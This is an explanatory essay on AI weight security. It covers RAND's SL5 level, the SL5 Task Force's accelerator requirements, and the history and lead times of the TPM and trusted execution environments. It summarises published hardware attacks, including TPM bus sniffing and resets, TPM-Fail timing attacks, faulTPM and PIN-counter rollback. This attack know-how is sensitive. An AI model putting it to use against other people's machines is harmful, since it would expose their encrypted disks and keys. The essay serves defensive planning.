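# How long security hardware has taken to go from research to dependable use, and what that implies for protecting AI model weights

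## What the highest level of weight security needs from hardware

An AI model's weights are the numbers that make it up. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers using a very large body of data, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Protecting the weights of the most capable models from theft, including theft by governments, is now its own field of computer security. The hardest part depends on chips with protections that no manufacturer yet offers in full.

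Stealing a model is far cheaper than making one. In its study of weight security, RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would not have to pay. The thief would still need the model's architecture (its layout before training), which may be possible to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, whose cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. The thief would also escape any monitoring and usage limits the developer had in place. The size of the weights favours the defender, because a leading model's weights run to terabytes, which makes them slow to copy out and hard to hide on the way.

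Encryption can protect weights on a disk or while they cross a network, but an ordinary processor computes on unencrypted numbers. To answer even one question, the chip has to hold the weights it is working on in readable form. (Cryptographers have methods for computing on encrypted data, but these require many times more computation for every operation.) The secrecy of the weights during use therefore depends on the machine. Security software on that machine offers little protection, because whoever controls the machine can usually change the software. RAND reached this conclusion even for the second-highest of its five security levels, where it does not rely on software assurances or general-purpose hardware for the critical protections and wants them in the hardware itself.

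### A model on a rented server

Suppose an AI company rents a server in somebody else's data centre to run its model. The server has a central processor (CPU), which runs the operating system, and several AI accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which do the model's arithmetic. The company has sent its weights as an encrypted file and now has to decide whether to send the key.

On an ordinary server, a company that sends the key to its weights must trust the server's operator. The operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers, can access all of the machine's memory, and so can anyone who has broken into either of them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that prevents even the machine's operating system, hypervisor or owner from reading or altering the code and data inside it. The company's program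 decrypts the weights and runs the model inside the TEE, where the operator's software cannot read them.

Confidential computing is the practice of running programs inside TEEs. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as encrypting data while a computer processes it in memory. That is slightly loose, since the processor still does arithmetic on unencrypted numbers. With memory encryption, the processor encrypts whatever it writes to its memory chips and decrypts whatever it reads back, using a key that never leaves the processor, so a person who copies the contents of the chips gets gibberish.

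But the company is far from the server, so a dishonest operator could run a program that imitates a TEE. A root of trust and attestation guard against this. The root of trust is the component on which all other checks depend, and it usually holds a secret key that the manufacturer set when it made the chip. When the server starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads and signs the list of fingerprints with a key that traces back to the root of trust. This signed list, called an attestation, identifies the device and its software to a remote party. The company checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, compares the fingerprints with those of the code it approved, and only then sends the key that decrypts its weights. An attacker who extracts the root of trust's secret key from a chip may be able to forge the attestation, and the company would then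 hand its weights to an unprotected machine.

Even a genuine TEE leaks information through side channels, which are physical effects of running a program. The operator can time the calculations, measure how much power the chip draws, or watch which parts of a shared cache (a small, fast memory) the program uses. Attackers have recovered secret keys this way. For its highest level, RAND wants the model's running time to be independent of the values of the weights, along with injected noise and delays on external connections.

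Whether the company is safe depends on the threat model, which lists the attackers and attacks that the vendor intends the product to withstand and those it excludes. If the vendor excluded physical attacks and a technician in the data centre works for a foreign intelligence service, the TEE can perform exactly as advertised and the company can still lose its weights. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs had no protection against physical attack, and it made such protection a condition for relying on the technology even at its fourth security level. At that level, RAND also required that the key to the weights originate in the TEE and stay there, and that the TEE run only audited, signed code that outputs only the model's responses.

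### RAND's Security Level 5

RAND's levels rank defences by the attackers they should stop. Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest, describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. These are the few operations to which the strongest states give priority. The definition requires only a plausible claim, and the claim need not cover every such operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an operation of this kind as the equivalent of 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

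An attacker like that will get through some of the defences, and the highest level is designed to allow for this. The benchmark includes everything from the four lower levels and adds, among other things, armed guards, formal proofs that key hardware components are correct, and eight independent security layers. For the layers to count as independent, the security team must believe that each would hold even if all the others had failed completely, test each one separately, and count the failure of any single layer as a failure of the whole system. Level 3 needs two such layers and level 4 needs four. RAND doubles the number again because the strongest states can find zero-days (flaws the vendor does not yet know about) at a high rate.

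RAND gives two ways of storing the weights at this level. One is a network with no connection to the outside world. Data may leave it only rarely, after review by several people, and on devices with at most a hundredth of the capacity needed for the full weights. The total may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month, so a two-terabyte model would take over three years to get out. RAND expects training and research that needs direct access to the weights to happen in such a network.

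A model that nobody outside the room can use has little commercial value, so for serving customers RAND recommends a device similar to a hardware security module (HSM), but with an interface for machine learning. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that uses a key on request but never releases it. Banks and certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites) keep their most valuable keys in HSMs. The weights, as well as their decryption key, would exist only inside the new device's TEE. The hardware would restrict use to inference (running the model) and a limited form of fine-tuning, and a tamperproof enclosure would surround the device.

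RAND knew of no existing device of this kind and left significant questions open. A large model runs on many chips, so the devices would have to exchange data quickly. An operator who needs more capacity will want to copy weights from one device to another, which the design is meant to prevent. Someone who can fine-tune a model and see the results might also be able to use them to reconstruct the weights.

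In 2024, RAND wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It thought that an AI company would probably need help from the national security community to get there. The people it interviewed disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the level 3 benchmark would be enough against any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Nearly all agreed that confidential computing, done properly, would be a major improvement and was feasible in the near term, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

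OpenAI and Anthropic are still some way from the highest level. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report from December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. Anthropic disputed the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. But in an August risk report, Anthropic had said that state attackers with novel chains of zero-days were outside the scope of its safeguards and that no frontier developer meets that bar.

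### Five features for the accelerator

The most detailed public account of what SL5 would require from chips comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort begun in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI companies, data centre operators, chip providers and former officials. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group aims for American AI companies to be able to adopt SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its draft standard, version 0.1, released in March 2026. The draft covers only the requirements that take years to prepare, with 2028 or 2029 as the target. The web edition, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), was updated on June 4, 2026, and is still version 0.1.

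In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues build the protections into the accelerator instead of using a separate HSM-like device like RAND's. They place the accelerators inside "weight enclaves", which are isolated networks with a hard physical cap on how much data can leave. Unlike RAND's device, an enclave would support training and research on the model's internals as well as inference. The accelerator has to keep the weights safe even when an attacker controls the host (the CPU and its software), taps the cables between chips or has physical access to the hardware. Five features are meant to achieve this.

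The accelerator needs its own root of trust, with an identity that the manufacturer fixes in the hardware, for example by burning a key into fuses on the chip. A dedicated secure element stores the identity key and other keys where the host cannot reach them. The accelerator can then produce attestations for the owner of the weights, and accelerators can check one another's identity before they exchange data, without relying on the host as a go-between.

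Device-controlled memory isolation means that the accelerator controls which parts of its memory the host can read. Normally, the host has direct access to much of an accelerator's memory to move data in and out. Under the draft, the accelerator would shut off that access before decrypting anything and restore it only after encrypting outgoing data. Even an administrator with full control of the host could not override the setting.

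Leading models are too large for one chip, so parts of the weights and intermediate results constantly move between accelerators. Encrypted interconnects protect this traffic from anyone who taps the links. The draft puts the encryption in hardware.

Tamper protection defends against attackers with physical access to the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues want it to cover every place where confidential data is unencrypted, including the compute cores and the accelerator's memory, whereas many security chips protect only the small component that stores the keys. The chip should detect tampering and may respond by erasing its secrets. They also want safeguards during design and manufacture, because an attacker who alters the chip at the factory could install a back door that bypasses all the other protections.

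The last feature is execution integrity, which means the accelerator runs only code that carries an approved cryptographic signature. This applies to both the firmware (the chip's built-in control software) and the small programs that make up a model's calculations. Signatures alone are not enough, because an attacker who controls the host might combine approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising remedies. Firmware could check that operations run in an approved sequence, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, or developers could merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that these leak nothing. The draft leaves open whether either remedy is practical for the work an AI company does, including training, fine-tuning, running the finished model and studying its internals.

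These five features depend on each other too much to count as five of RAND's eight layers. Firmware implements the memory isolation, the attestation and the encrypted data paths, so an attacker who can replace the firmware can disable all three at once. The check that keeps out bad firmware depends in turn on keys in the hardware. Even if a chip had all five features, most of the layers would still have to come from guards, isolated networks and bandwidth limits.

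An AI company also cannot add the features to chips it already owns. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the features must be in the design before tapeout, when the designers send the finished design to the factory. They advise companies to write the features into purchase contracts, to approach chip makers while the architecture can still change, and to test a sample of the accelerators on delivery. Unlike most software flaws, a circuit found missing in that test cannot be fixed until the next generation of the chip.

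Thiergart and colleagues say that such features take years to develop, but they don't say how many years, and they leave open whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time. The best available evidence on how long development takes is the history of earlier hardware in the same family: the Trusted Platform Module, a small chip that stores keys and records what a computer loads at start-up; Intel SGX and AMD SEV, two TEEs for CPUs; and confidential computing on GPUs.

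## Where a lead time starts and ends

A lead time is the number of years between two milestones in a technology's history. We can't say how long security hardware took without specifying both milestones, and the choice can change the answer by more than a decade.

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) found that the common claim that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients came from three studies with different start and end points. One measured from original research to use in practice, one measured from a drug's discovery to its sale, and one followed advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of scientific papers. Because the studies measured different intervals, their agreement on 17 years is weak evidence for the figure. The research-to-practice figure is also imprecise, because it is the sum of averages from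 studies of separate stages. One of those studies found a range of 6 to 13 years, which puts the total between 17 and 23.

The lead time for new software also depends on where the count starts and ends. *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1998) describes a 1985 study in which Redwine and Riddle followed technologies such as the Unix operating system from basic research to popular use. The technologies took 11 to 23 years, with a mean of 17, to go from the first formulation of the concept to being ready to spread through the profession. Once developers had built a technology, it took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available.

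### Seven milestones

Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, started from nearly 200 possible milestones for medical research and cut them to 11. They looked for milestones that have a clear date, mark a key point in the process and can be found in generally available information. For security hardware, seven milestones come reasonably close to meeting those criteria:

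1. First academic idea: the earliest publication that describes the product's main protection and defends against the same kind of attacker.
2. Vendor proposal or specification: the first public document in which a manufacturer or standards body describes the design in enough detail for others to plan software around it.
3. First silicon: the date on which customers could first buy a chip containing the circuits, whether or not any software used them.
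4. General availability: the date on which any customer could first use the feature for production work with the vendor's support, on a PC or a rented cloud machine. Previews and invitation-only trials do not count.
5. Default use: the date from which an ordinary buyer or cloud customer gets the feature switched on without asking for it.
6. First break: the first published attack on a product already on sale that defeats a guarantee the vendor had claimed.
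7. Dependable use: the date on which customers have relied on the feature in routine production for two years, with no break left unrepaired, against a stated attacker.

A security feature can become generally available long after the first chips that support it. NVIDIA's H100 was already on the market when the company declared the chip's support for confidential computing on a single GPU "generally available" with version 12.4 of CUDA, its software platform. Customers who rent GPUs also have to wait for a cloud provider to offer the feature, so the lead time for rented hardware should end on the provider's date.

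The milestones don't have to come in this order. Researchers may break a product before anyone turns it on by default, and some products never become the default.

Redwine and Riddle measured popularity by the share of the software community that a technology had reached, with thresholds at 40% and 70%. A share would be a better measure for hardware too, but vendors seldom publish how many customers run programs inside a TEE, whereas they do document default settings. The share also depends on who is counted. Pfleeger argues for counting only the people for whom a technology is suitable, and someone who hosts a public website may have no use for confidential computing.

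Dependable use is the hardest milestone to assign a date to. The two-year period is a convention, chosen because a much shorter one would count products as dependable when nobody had yet attacked them. A break does not interrupt the two years if the vendor has a repair ready on the day the break is published. Otherwise, the count restarts from zero when the repair arrives. This rule is lenient, since the flaw existed before publication and somebody else may have found it first.

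A remote customer should also be able to verify a repair, because the break is still open for that customer until they can tell repaired machines from unrepaired ones. *Intel SGX Explained*, a technical analysis of SGX by Costan and Devadas, gives an example from Intel's Trusted Execution Technology, a predecessor of SGX. It relied on a start-up module that Intel had signed, but early versions did not include the module's fingerprint in the attestation. When researchers found exploitable flaws in the module, Intel could not revoke the old signatures and had to revise the attestation.

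### Starting the clock for enclaves

SGX protects programs in areas of memory that Intel calls enclaves. (The "weight enclaves" in the SL5 draft are networks and are unrelated.) Intel's engineers set out the design in *Innovative instructions and software model for isolated execution* (McKeen, Alexandrovich and colleagues, 2013), which described 17 new processor instructions for creating and running enclaves.

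Much of the idea was 13 years old by then. *Architectural Support for Copy and Tamper Resistant Software* (Lie, Thekkath and colleagues, 2000) had proposed a processor called XOM, for "execute only memory". It ran programs in sealed compartments, trusted neither the operating system nor any memory outside the chip, and encrypted the compartments' data before it left the processor. But an attacker who controlled the memory could supply an old copy of the data, and the processor might not detect it. A 2003 technical report, *The aegis Processor Architecture for Tamper-Evident and Tamper-Resistant Processing* (Suh, Clarke and colleagues), closed this gap by having the processor check that whatever it reads is the latest value it wrote.

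Costan and Devadas trace SGX back to both XOM and AEGIS. They credit XOM with introducing isolated containers that untrusted software manages, and they say AEGIS inspired one of SGX's memory checks. Devadas helped design AEGIS, so he has some interest in seeing it credited, but the shared features appear in the original papers.

The argument for starting in 2013 is that nobody was turning XOM or AEGIS into a product. Lie and colleagues designed XOM to stop people from copying software, and it had no attestation. A XOM container could not survive a page fault, which happens routinely when a program needs memory that the operating system has moved elsewhere. Suh and colleagues tested AEGIS only in simulation, where full protection slowed most programs by less than 25% and the worst-affected program by 55%.

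The starting date of 2000 is not obvious either. Suh and colleagues cite work from 1994 and 1999 on secure coprocessors, which are small separate computers inside a casing that senses tampering. An idea can usually be traced back another step. The requirement that the attacker be of the same kind excludes the coprocessors, because they generally trusted their own system software and XOM did not. That makes XOM in 2000 the first academic idea for enclaves and Intel's 2013 paper the vendor proposal.

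Every lead time for SGX therefore has two values, which differ by 13 years. The vendor's proposal is the fairer starting point if engineers already know how to build a feature and only need a manufacturer to commit to it. Some features of the SL5 draft, such as execution integrity, are not at that stage, so their estimates should also include some of the years before the proposal.

### Present but switched off

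By around 2011, TPMs had reached general availability but were a long way from default use. PC makers had shipped more than 400 million of them in eight years, though many were turned off. The count comes from *The Case for Turning on Trusted Platform Modules*, a US National Security Agency white paper on the website of the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard. In 2005 the group had recommended, partly for privacy, that users should have to opt in. Several major vendors responded by delivering computers with the TPM disabled, and others left it in varying states. The agency thought this inconsistency had discouraged developers from writing software that used the chip.

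Different customers can also get different defaults. Windows 11 requires a TPM, but most motherboards sold to people who build their own computers ship with it turned off, according to Microsoft's *Enable TPM 2.0 on your PC*. NVIDIA describes running the H100 without confidential computing as standard operation, but its *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* covers software for running GPU clusters in which the default is "on". An operator who sets up that software for confidential work has already chosen confidential computing, so the milestone depends on the default for an ordinary H100.

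A chip can also be switched on without being used for the function in question. Costan and Devadas note that although TPMs are widespread, few security systems use their attestation. The attestation covers the whole operating system and all its drivers, which change so often that nobody can maintain a list of acceptable fingerprints. A TPM that protects a disk's encryption key every day may never send an attestation, so a date for default use has to be tied to a function as well as a chip.

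### Dependable against whom

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the server. It defeated the newest TEEs from Intel and AMD and, as SecurityWeek reported, the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, which depends on them. Intel repeated in a security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD also considered them out of scope and planned no fix. The security writer Bruce Schneier disagreed in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), calling physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

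Schneier has a point, and an earlier claim by Intel's own engineers supports it. In 2013 McKeen and colleagues wrote that SGX would encrypt and check whatever left the processor, so that memory probes could not view, modify or replay an enclave's data. (Intel has since changed how its servers encrypt memory.) But a vendor is entitled to sell a product with limits, and a customer who knows the limits can put guards around the machine.

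Whether an attack counts as a break should depend on the threat model that the vendor had published before the attack. An attack that the threat model already excluded goes into a separate count and does not interrupt the two years. An attack that the vendor excludes only afterwards still counts as a break, because otherwise a company could make any product qualify as dependable by excluding each attack as it appeared. TEE.fail goes into the separate count because Intel had excluded such attacks before TEE.fail appeared.

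Vendors also exclude some attacks that require no physical access. In its bulletin *TDXRay* (May 2026), AMD responded to a paper on Intel's latest TEE, in which researchers used software on the host to trace which parts of memory a protected program was using. AMD described all the side-channel techniques in the paper as known, documented and outside the threat model of its own product, and advised developers to write programs whose memory access does not depend on secrets. The operator of a rented server controls the host's software, so this exclusion leaves the customer exposed to the operator even without physical tampering.

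"Dependable" therefore has two meanings, and a product needs a separate date for each. A product is dependable against the attacker its vendor designed for when it meets the two-year test within the limits the vendor set. It is dependable against a state with physical access only if a well-funded laboratory that has the machine cannot extract its secrets. The vendor's exclusions don't count in this second case, and the product fails if there is any working attack without a fix.

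An AI company that wants SL5 needs hardware of the second kind, or enough other layers of defence to make up for not having it. A product could satisfy its vendor's threat model for ten years without getting any closer to being that kind of hardware. Public evidence can show that a product fails against a state, as TEE.fail did, but it can't really show that a product would withstand one, because the attackers who matter most don't publish their results.

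### Secret breaks and forgotten projects

The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring. Unlike academics, who publish the breaks they find, intelligence services have strong reasons to keep theirs secret, so a state that tried something similar on a server in its custody would be unlikely to announce it.

The published date of a first break is the latest possible date, because somebody may have broken the product years before. A date for dependable use may therefore be too early, or the product may never have been dependable. A period without published breaks can also mean that few researchers were looking, which is likely when a product is new, expensive or little used.

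Studies that work backwards from successes also distort the record, because they miss research that led nowhere. Morris and colleagues list several such studies, including one that began with medical papers cited more than 1,000 times and looked for the first description of each treatment. Pfleeger mentions companies that bought their programmers design tools that later disappeared from the market.

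When Suh and colleagues wrote about AEGIS, Microsoft was planning to build a protected environment called Palladium into future versions of Windows, on top of the hardware that became the TPM. Microsoft never shipped Palladium as planned. A history of the TPM that leaves out Palladium records a success and its lead time but omits a related failure.

The TPM, SGX, SEV and confidential GPUs are familiar because they reached customers. Their lead times show how long such projects take when they succeed, but a planner would also want to know how many fail. Security breaks that were kept secret and projects that were forgotten both make the past look more encouraging than it was, so the dates for these four technologies are best treated as optimistic.

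Those dates belong in the table below. If a technology has not yet reached a milestone, its lead time to that milestone is at least the time elapsed so far.

| Milestone | TPM | Intel SGX | AMD SEV | Confidential GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First academic idea | | | | |
| Vendor proposal or specification | | | | |
| First silicon | | | | |
| General availability | | | | |
| Default use | | | | |
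| First break | | | | |
| First attack outside the vendor's threat model | | | | |
| Dependable against the vendor's attacker | | | | |
| Dependable against a state with physical access | | | | |

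## The gap between shipping and use in the Trusted Platform Module

PC makers have sold computers with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) since 2002. Microsoft did not require new Windows PCs to ship with one enabled until 2016, and ordinary owners' disks have come to depend on it only in the last few years. The TPM is simpler than a TEE because it performs only a fixed set of operations and doesn't run its owner's programs. But it provides a root of trust and attestation, both of which the SL5 draft calls for in AI accelerators, and customers have had it for longer than SGX, SEV or confidential GPUs.

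### How a TPM unlocks a disk

A TPM starts working before the operating system does. When a PC turns on, the first piece of firmware computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes) of the next piece and sends it to the TPM before running that code. The next piece does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Engineers call these hashes measurements.

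The TPM keeps the measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM joins the new measurement to the old value and stores a hash of the two:

new value = hash(old value ‖ measurement)

A register that starts at zero and receives measurements A and B ends up holding hash(hash(0 ‖ A) ‖ B). Changing A, B or their order changes the result. Malicious code that runs early can't erase its own measurement afterwards, because only a reset of the TPM returns the register to zero. The TPM only records the measurement and doesn't stop the code from running.

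BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, uses this record to control when the disk unlocks. It encrypts the disk with one key and encrypts that key with another, the volume master key. The TPM seals the volume master key, which means that it encrypts the key together with the values that certain registers must hold for the key to be released. BitLocker then stores the sealed package on an unencrypted part of the disk (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, *faulTPM*, 2023).

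At the next start, the TPM compares its registers with the condition and releases the volume master key only if they match. The values differ if somebody has replaced the boot software, and if somebody has moved the disk to another computer, the TPM there cannot decrypt the package. In both cases BitLocker asks for a recovery key that the owner saved during setup. *Not Discrete Enough* (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025) reports that the condition on Windows 11 covers two registers. Register 7 records which start-up software the PC is set to accept, and register 11 must still be at zero. Windows extends register 11 once it has the key, so that later programs cannot get the key from the TPM.

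With the default settings, the disk unlocks before the owner types anything, and only the Windows login screen keeps a thief from the files. The owner can also set a PIN that the TPM must receive before it releases the key. Under the settings that Microsoft documents, the TPM locks after 32 wrong guesses and then allows one more every ten minutes, which makes a PIN of four or six digits worth having.

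The same registers support attestation. When a company wants to check a laptop before letting it onto the office network, it sends a random number, and the TPM signs that number together with its register values. The signed result is called a quote, and the random number shows that the quote is fresh. The TPM's root of trust is an endorsement key that the manufacturer puts in each chip.

TPMs come in two main forms. A discrete TPM is a separate, tamper-resistant chip on the motherboard. A firmware TPM is a program that runs on a small security processor inside the CPU or chipset, and most modern PCs have this kind. Both kinds offer the same functions, but attackers reach them in different ways.

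### From specification to default setting

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance in October 1999, and the alliance published its first specification in January 2001. In 2002, IBM put a chip based on it in the ThinkPad T30 laptop. Version 1.1b of the specification, the first to reach many PCs, followed in 2003, when the Trusted Computing Group took over from the alliance.

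Microsoft says it invented the registers, sealing and attestation and contributed them to the original TPM design. But Windows had no disk encryption that used them until January 2007, when Windows Vista introduced BitLocker, which worked with TPM 1.2. That version became an international standard in 2009, and the Trusted Computing Group was still revising it in March 2011.

Version 2.0 came out in April 2014 and was not compatible with version 1.2. Microsoft's *TPM recommendations* explains that version 1.2 allowed only RSA encryption and the SHA-1 hash function, which governments and companies were abandoning for security reasons. Version 2.0 lets manufacturers adopt newer algorithms.

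Microsoft planned to require TPM 2.0 in all certified Windows 8.1 computers from January 2015, but made it optional in December 2014. From July 28, 2016, makers of new Windows PC models had to include a TPM 2.0 and enable it by default. In June 2021, Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would also require TPM 2.0 (Practical 365, *Windows 11 TPM Requirement in Context*), and it released Windows 11 that October.

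The default for disk encryption changed later still. Jacob and colleagues noted in 2023 that Windows 11 turned BitLocker on if the owner set up the PC with a Microsoft account. According to a Hungarian article, PCWPlus' *A Windows 11 titkosította a teljes PC-det*, Windows 11 began encrypting every fresh installation by default with its October 2024 update.

| Milestone | Date | Years since the alliance (October 1999) | Years since the specification (January 2001) |
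|---|---|---|---|
| First PC with the chip | 2002 | 3 | 1 |
| Disk encryption available in Windows | January 2007 | 7 | 6 |
| First break published | August 2007 | 8 | 7 |
| Version 2.0 | April 2014 | 14 | 13 |
| TPM enabled by default in new models | July 2016 | 17 | 15 |
| Windows 11 requires a TPM | October 2021 | 22 | 21 |
| Disk encryption on by default | October 2024 | 25 | 24 |

TPM chips were on sale about one year after the first specification, but it took 15 years for new PCs to come with one switched on. Microsoft's rule came only two years and three months after the release of version 2.0, but by then chip makers, PC makers and Microsoft had a decade of experience with earlier versions. The shorter interval is therefore a fair guide to how fast a revision can spread, but a poor one for a new kind of component. Researchers had described secure coprocessors, the TPM's closest ancestors,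 by 1994, and counting from that year adds seven years to every figure in the last column.

### Why so many TPMs sat idle

The people who designed the TPM blame the early delays partly on themselves. The Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025) collects the memories of four of them for the standard's 25th anniversary. Dave Grawrock, who chaired the working group, recalls that "we didn't know what we were building". Dave Challener says they tried to make it possible to solve all the problems they had in mind, including credit card payments, viruses and early ransomware.

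The vendors also disagreed about how to connect the chip to the rest of the PC. The specification assumed a single interface, but each of the five or six competing vendors had its own. Monty Wiseman, who negotiated with them, calls this the biggest challenge of the early days.

The TPM also drew public criticism. According to ITPro's *What is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)*, the media called it a "DRM chip", after digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films and music. Richard Stallman, the free software campaigner, called the idea "treacherous computing". Critics feared that a publisher could use attestation to reject any computer running software it didn't like, or withdraw approval of a program that somebody had already bought.

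Attestation does let a remote party refuse service to a computer because of the software it runs, so Grawrock is too quick to dismiss the objection as fearmongering. A company would want that power over its own laptops, but the objection was about who would use it and against whom. ITPro judges that the feared consequences have not come about, perhaps because publishers found it easier to control customers through online subscriptions. But the distrust was one reason for the 2005 opt-in recommendation that left so many TPMs switched off.

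Developers had little reason to write software for a chip that arrived switched off, and the lack of software gave users little reason to switch it on. Programs were also harder to write before version 2.0 because, according to Challener, every kind of object inside the TPM seemed to have its own method of authentication. Apple put TPMs in its first Intel-based Macs in 2006, never supplied an official driver, and soon dropped them. The developers of TrueCrypt, a popular disk encryption program, refused to support the TPM, arguing that an attacker with physical access or administrator rights could get around it.

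Even Microsoft's own software mostly did not require a TPM. Microsoft's table of Windows features lists the TPM as required for attestation and Device Encryption, the simplified version of BitLocker, but optional for BitLocker itself, the login system Windows Hello, and Credential Guard, which protects stored passwords. According to ITPro, Windows 11 will also run without a TPM if the owner uses a workaround and accepts that updates may stop.

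So engineering took up less than half of the 15 years. Before 2016, no single application had made buyers ask for the chip. Microsoft ended the deadlock that year by requiring the chip in PCs it certified for Windows.

### Breaks in certified chips

The TPM was first broken when few owners had any use for it. In July 2004, Bernhard Kauer discovered that software could reset a version 1.1 chip without restarting the computer. A reset clears the registers, so an attacker can then make them show any start-up sequence, which defeats both sealing and attestation. Kauer published the flaw in 2007.

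In October 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a code library that Infineon had used widely in its TPMs. The library generated RSA keys with a special structure that let anyone with the public half of a key work out the private half. The attacker didn't need access to the computer, since people share public keys freely. Infineon released firmware updates to PC makers, but the updates couldn't strengthen existing keys, so owners also had to replace their keys.

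In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) measured how long TPMs take to sign messages. They tested Intel's firmware TPM on five computers and discrete chips from Infineon, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics. On Intel's TPM and the STMicroelectronics chip, the signing time depended slightly on a secret number used in each signature, so they could recover the private key from enough timings. With administrator rights on the computer, they needed about 1,250 signatures and four minutes against Intel's TPM, and about 40,000 signatures and 80 minutes against the STMicroelectronics chip.

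The researchers also attacked Intel's TPM from a second computer on a quiet local network. The TPM held a virtual private network server's key, which they recovered in about five hours by timing some 44,000 connections. A busier network would have made the timings less precise. Intel learned of the flaw on February 1, 2019, and released a fix on November 12. STMicroelectronics learned of it in May and by September had a corrected version that withstood the attack.

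The STMicroelectronics chip was certified under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic devices, and Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories test a product against an agreed list of threats. Its Common Criteria level, EAL4+, was the highest that has international acceptance. The Trusted Computing Group's list of threats for TPMs explicitly includes timing attacks. TPM-Fail was therefore a break in the strict sense, because the chip had been certified to resist the kind of attack that succeeded.

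Moghimi and colleagues count this as the second time Common Criteria failed for TPMs, after ROCA. They recommend an evaluation process that keeps changing as attacks improve. That would help with new attacks, but the evaluators had missed a known type of flaw. Researchers had used a similar method in 2011 against OpenSSL, a widely used software library.

### Attacks on a stolen computer

A TPM's certificate covers only the chip, not the computer around it. Microsoft lists it as a feature of discrete TPMs that a PC maker can certify them separately from the rest of the system. But when a discrete TPM releases a disk key, the key travels to the CPU over wires on the motherboard, normally unencrypted. Fabio (2024), in *Beating Bitlocker In 43 Seconds*, reported that a hacker had intercepted a key in 43 seconds with less than $10 of hardware. Microsoft had maintained that such an attack required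 skill and lengthy access.

Using even less equipment, Werling, Zahin and Seifert showed in 2025 that TPM 2.0 still has the weakness Kauer found, and that anyone who can briefly touch the motherboard can exploit it. They decrypted the disks of a Lenovo laptop and a desktop PC, both running Windows 11 with default settings, in under ten minutes with at most $5 of materials. Requiring a PIN defeats this attack, and Microsoft also recommends a PIN to protect against interception.

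Firmware TPMs have no such exposed wires, but they are only as secure as the processor that runs them. Jacob and colleagues attacked the security processor in AMD's CPUs and extracted a secret unique to each chip, which gave them the entire contents of the TPM. Their equipment cost about $195. With practice, they could carry out the attack on an unfamiliar computer in two to three hours, and it worked on all three PCs they tried. Because the weakness is in the hardware, they expected no fix before the next generation of chips.

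The attack, faulTPM, also removes the TPM's limit on guesses. BitLocker has a second defence that slows each guess, but the researchers estimate that a four-digit PIN would still take only about half a second to crack, compared with about two years for a 20-character password. The Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll had no second defence, so a PIN gave its users no protection against the attack.

*faulTPM* (2023) and *Not Discrete Enough* (2025) share two authors but give opposite advice. *faulTPM* recommends discrete chips for most purposes, because nobody was known to have extracted everything from one. *Not Discrete Enough* recommends building the TPM into the CPU. Which is better depends mostly on whether the owner sets a PIN, and how long it is. A firmware TPM is better without a PIN, because breaking it takes hours and some skill, while a discrete chip is better with a short PIN, because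 it still limits the number of guesses. Few owners know which kind they have, and Windows uses both in the same way.

In *Hello Again* (November 2026), Werling, Prein and colleagues found a way around the limit on wrong guesses in many firmware TPMs. A firmware TPM has no storage of its own, so it keeps its encrypted records, including the number of wrong guesses, on a separate memory chip. An attacker who can restore an old copy of these records can reset the count and keep guessing. Many newer PCs have counters in the memory chip that should expose an old copy. Intel described such counters in 2013 and they became an industry standard in 2021, but *Hello Again* was the first public study of their security in PCs on sale.

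The counters failed in two ways. Memory chips from Winbond, which has more than a quarter of the market, leaked the key that authenticates the counters, and AMD's processors did not check that a counter had gone up. Two AMD desktops without the counters simply accepted old copies. On a BitLocker laptop, the researchers tried 236 PINs in a row at 34 a minute. At that rate, trying every six-digit PIN would take 20 days, compared with 19 years at one guess every ten minutes. A four-digit Windows Hello PIN would take at most 40 hours instead of 69 days.

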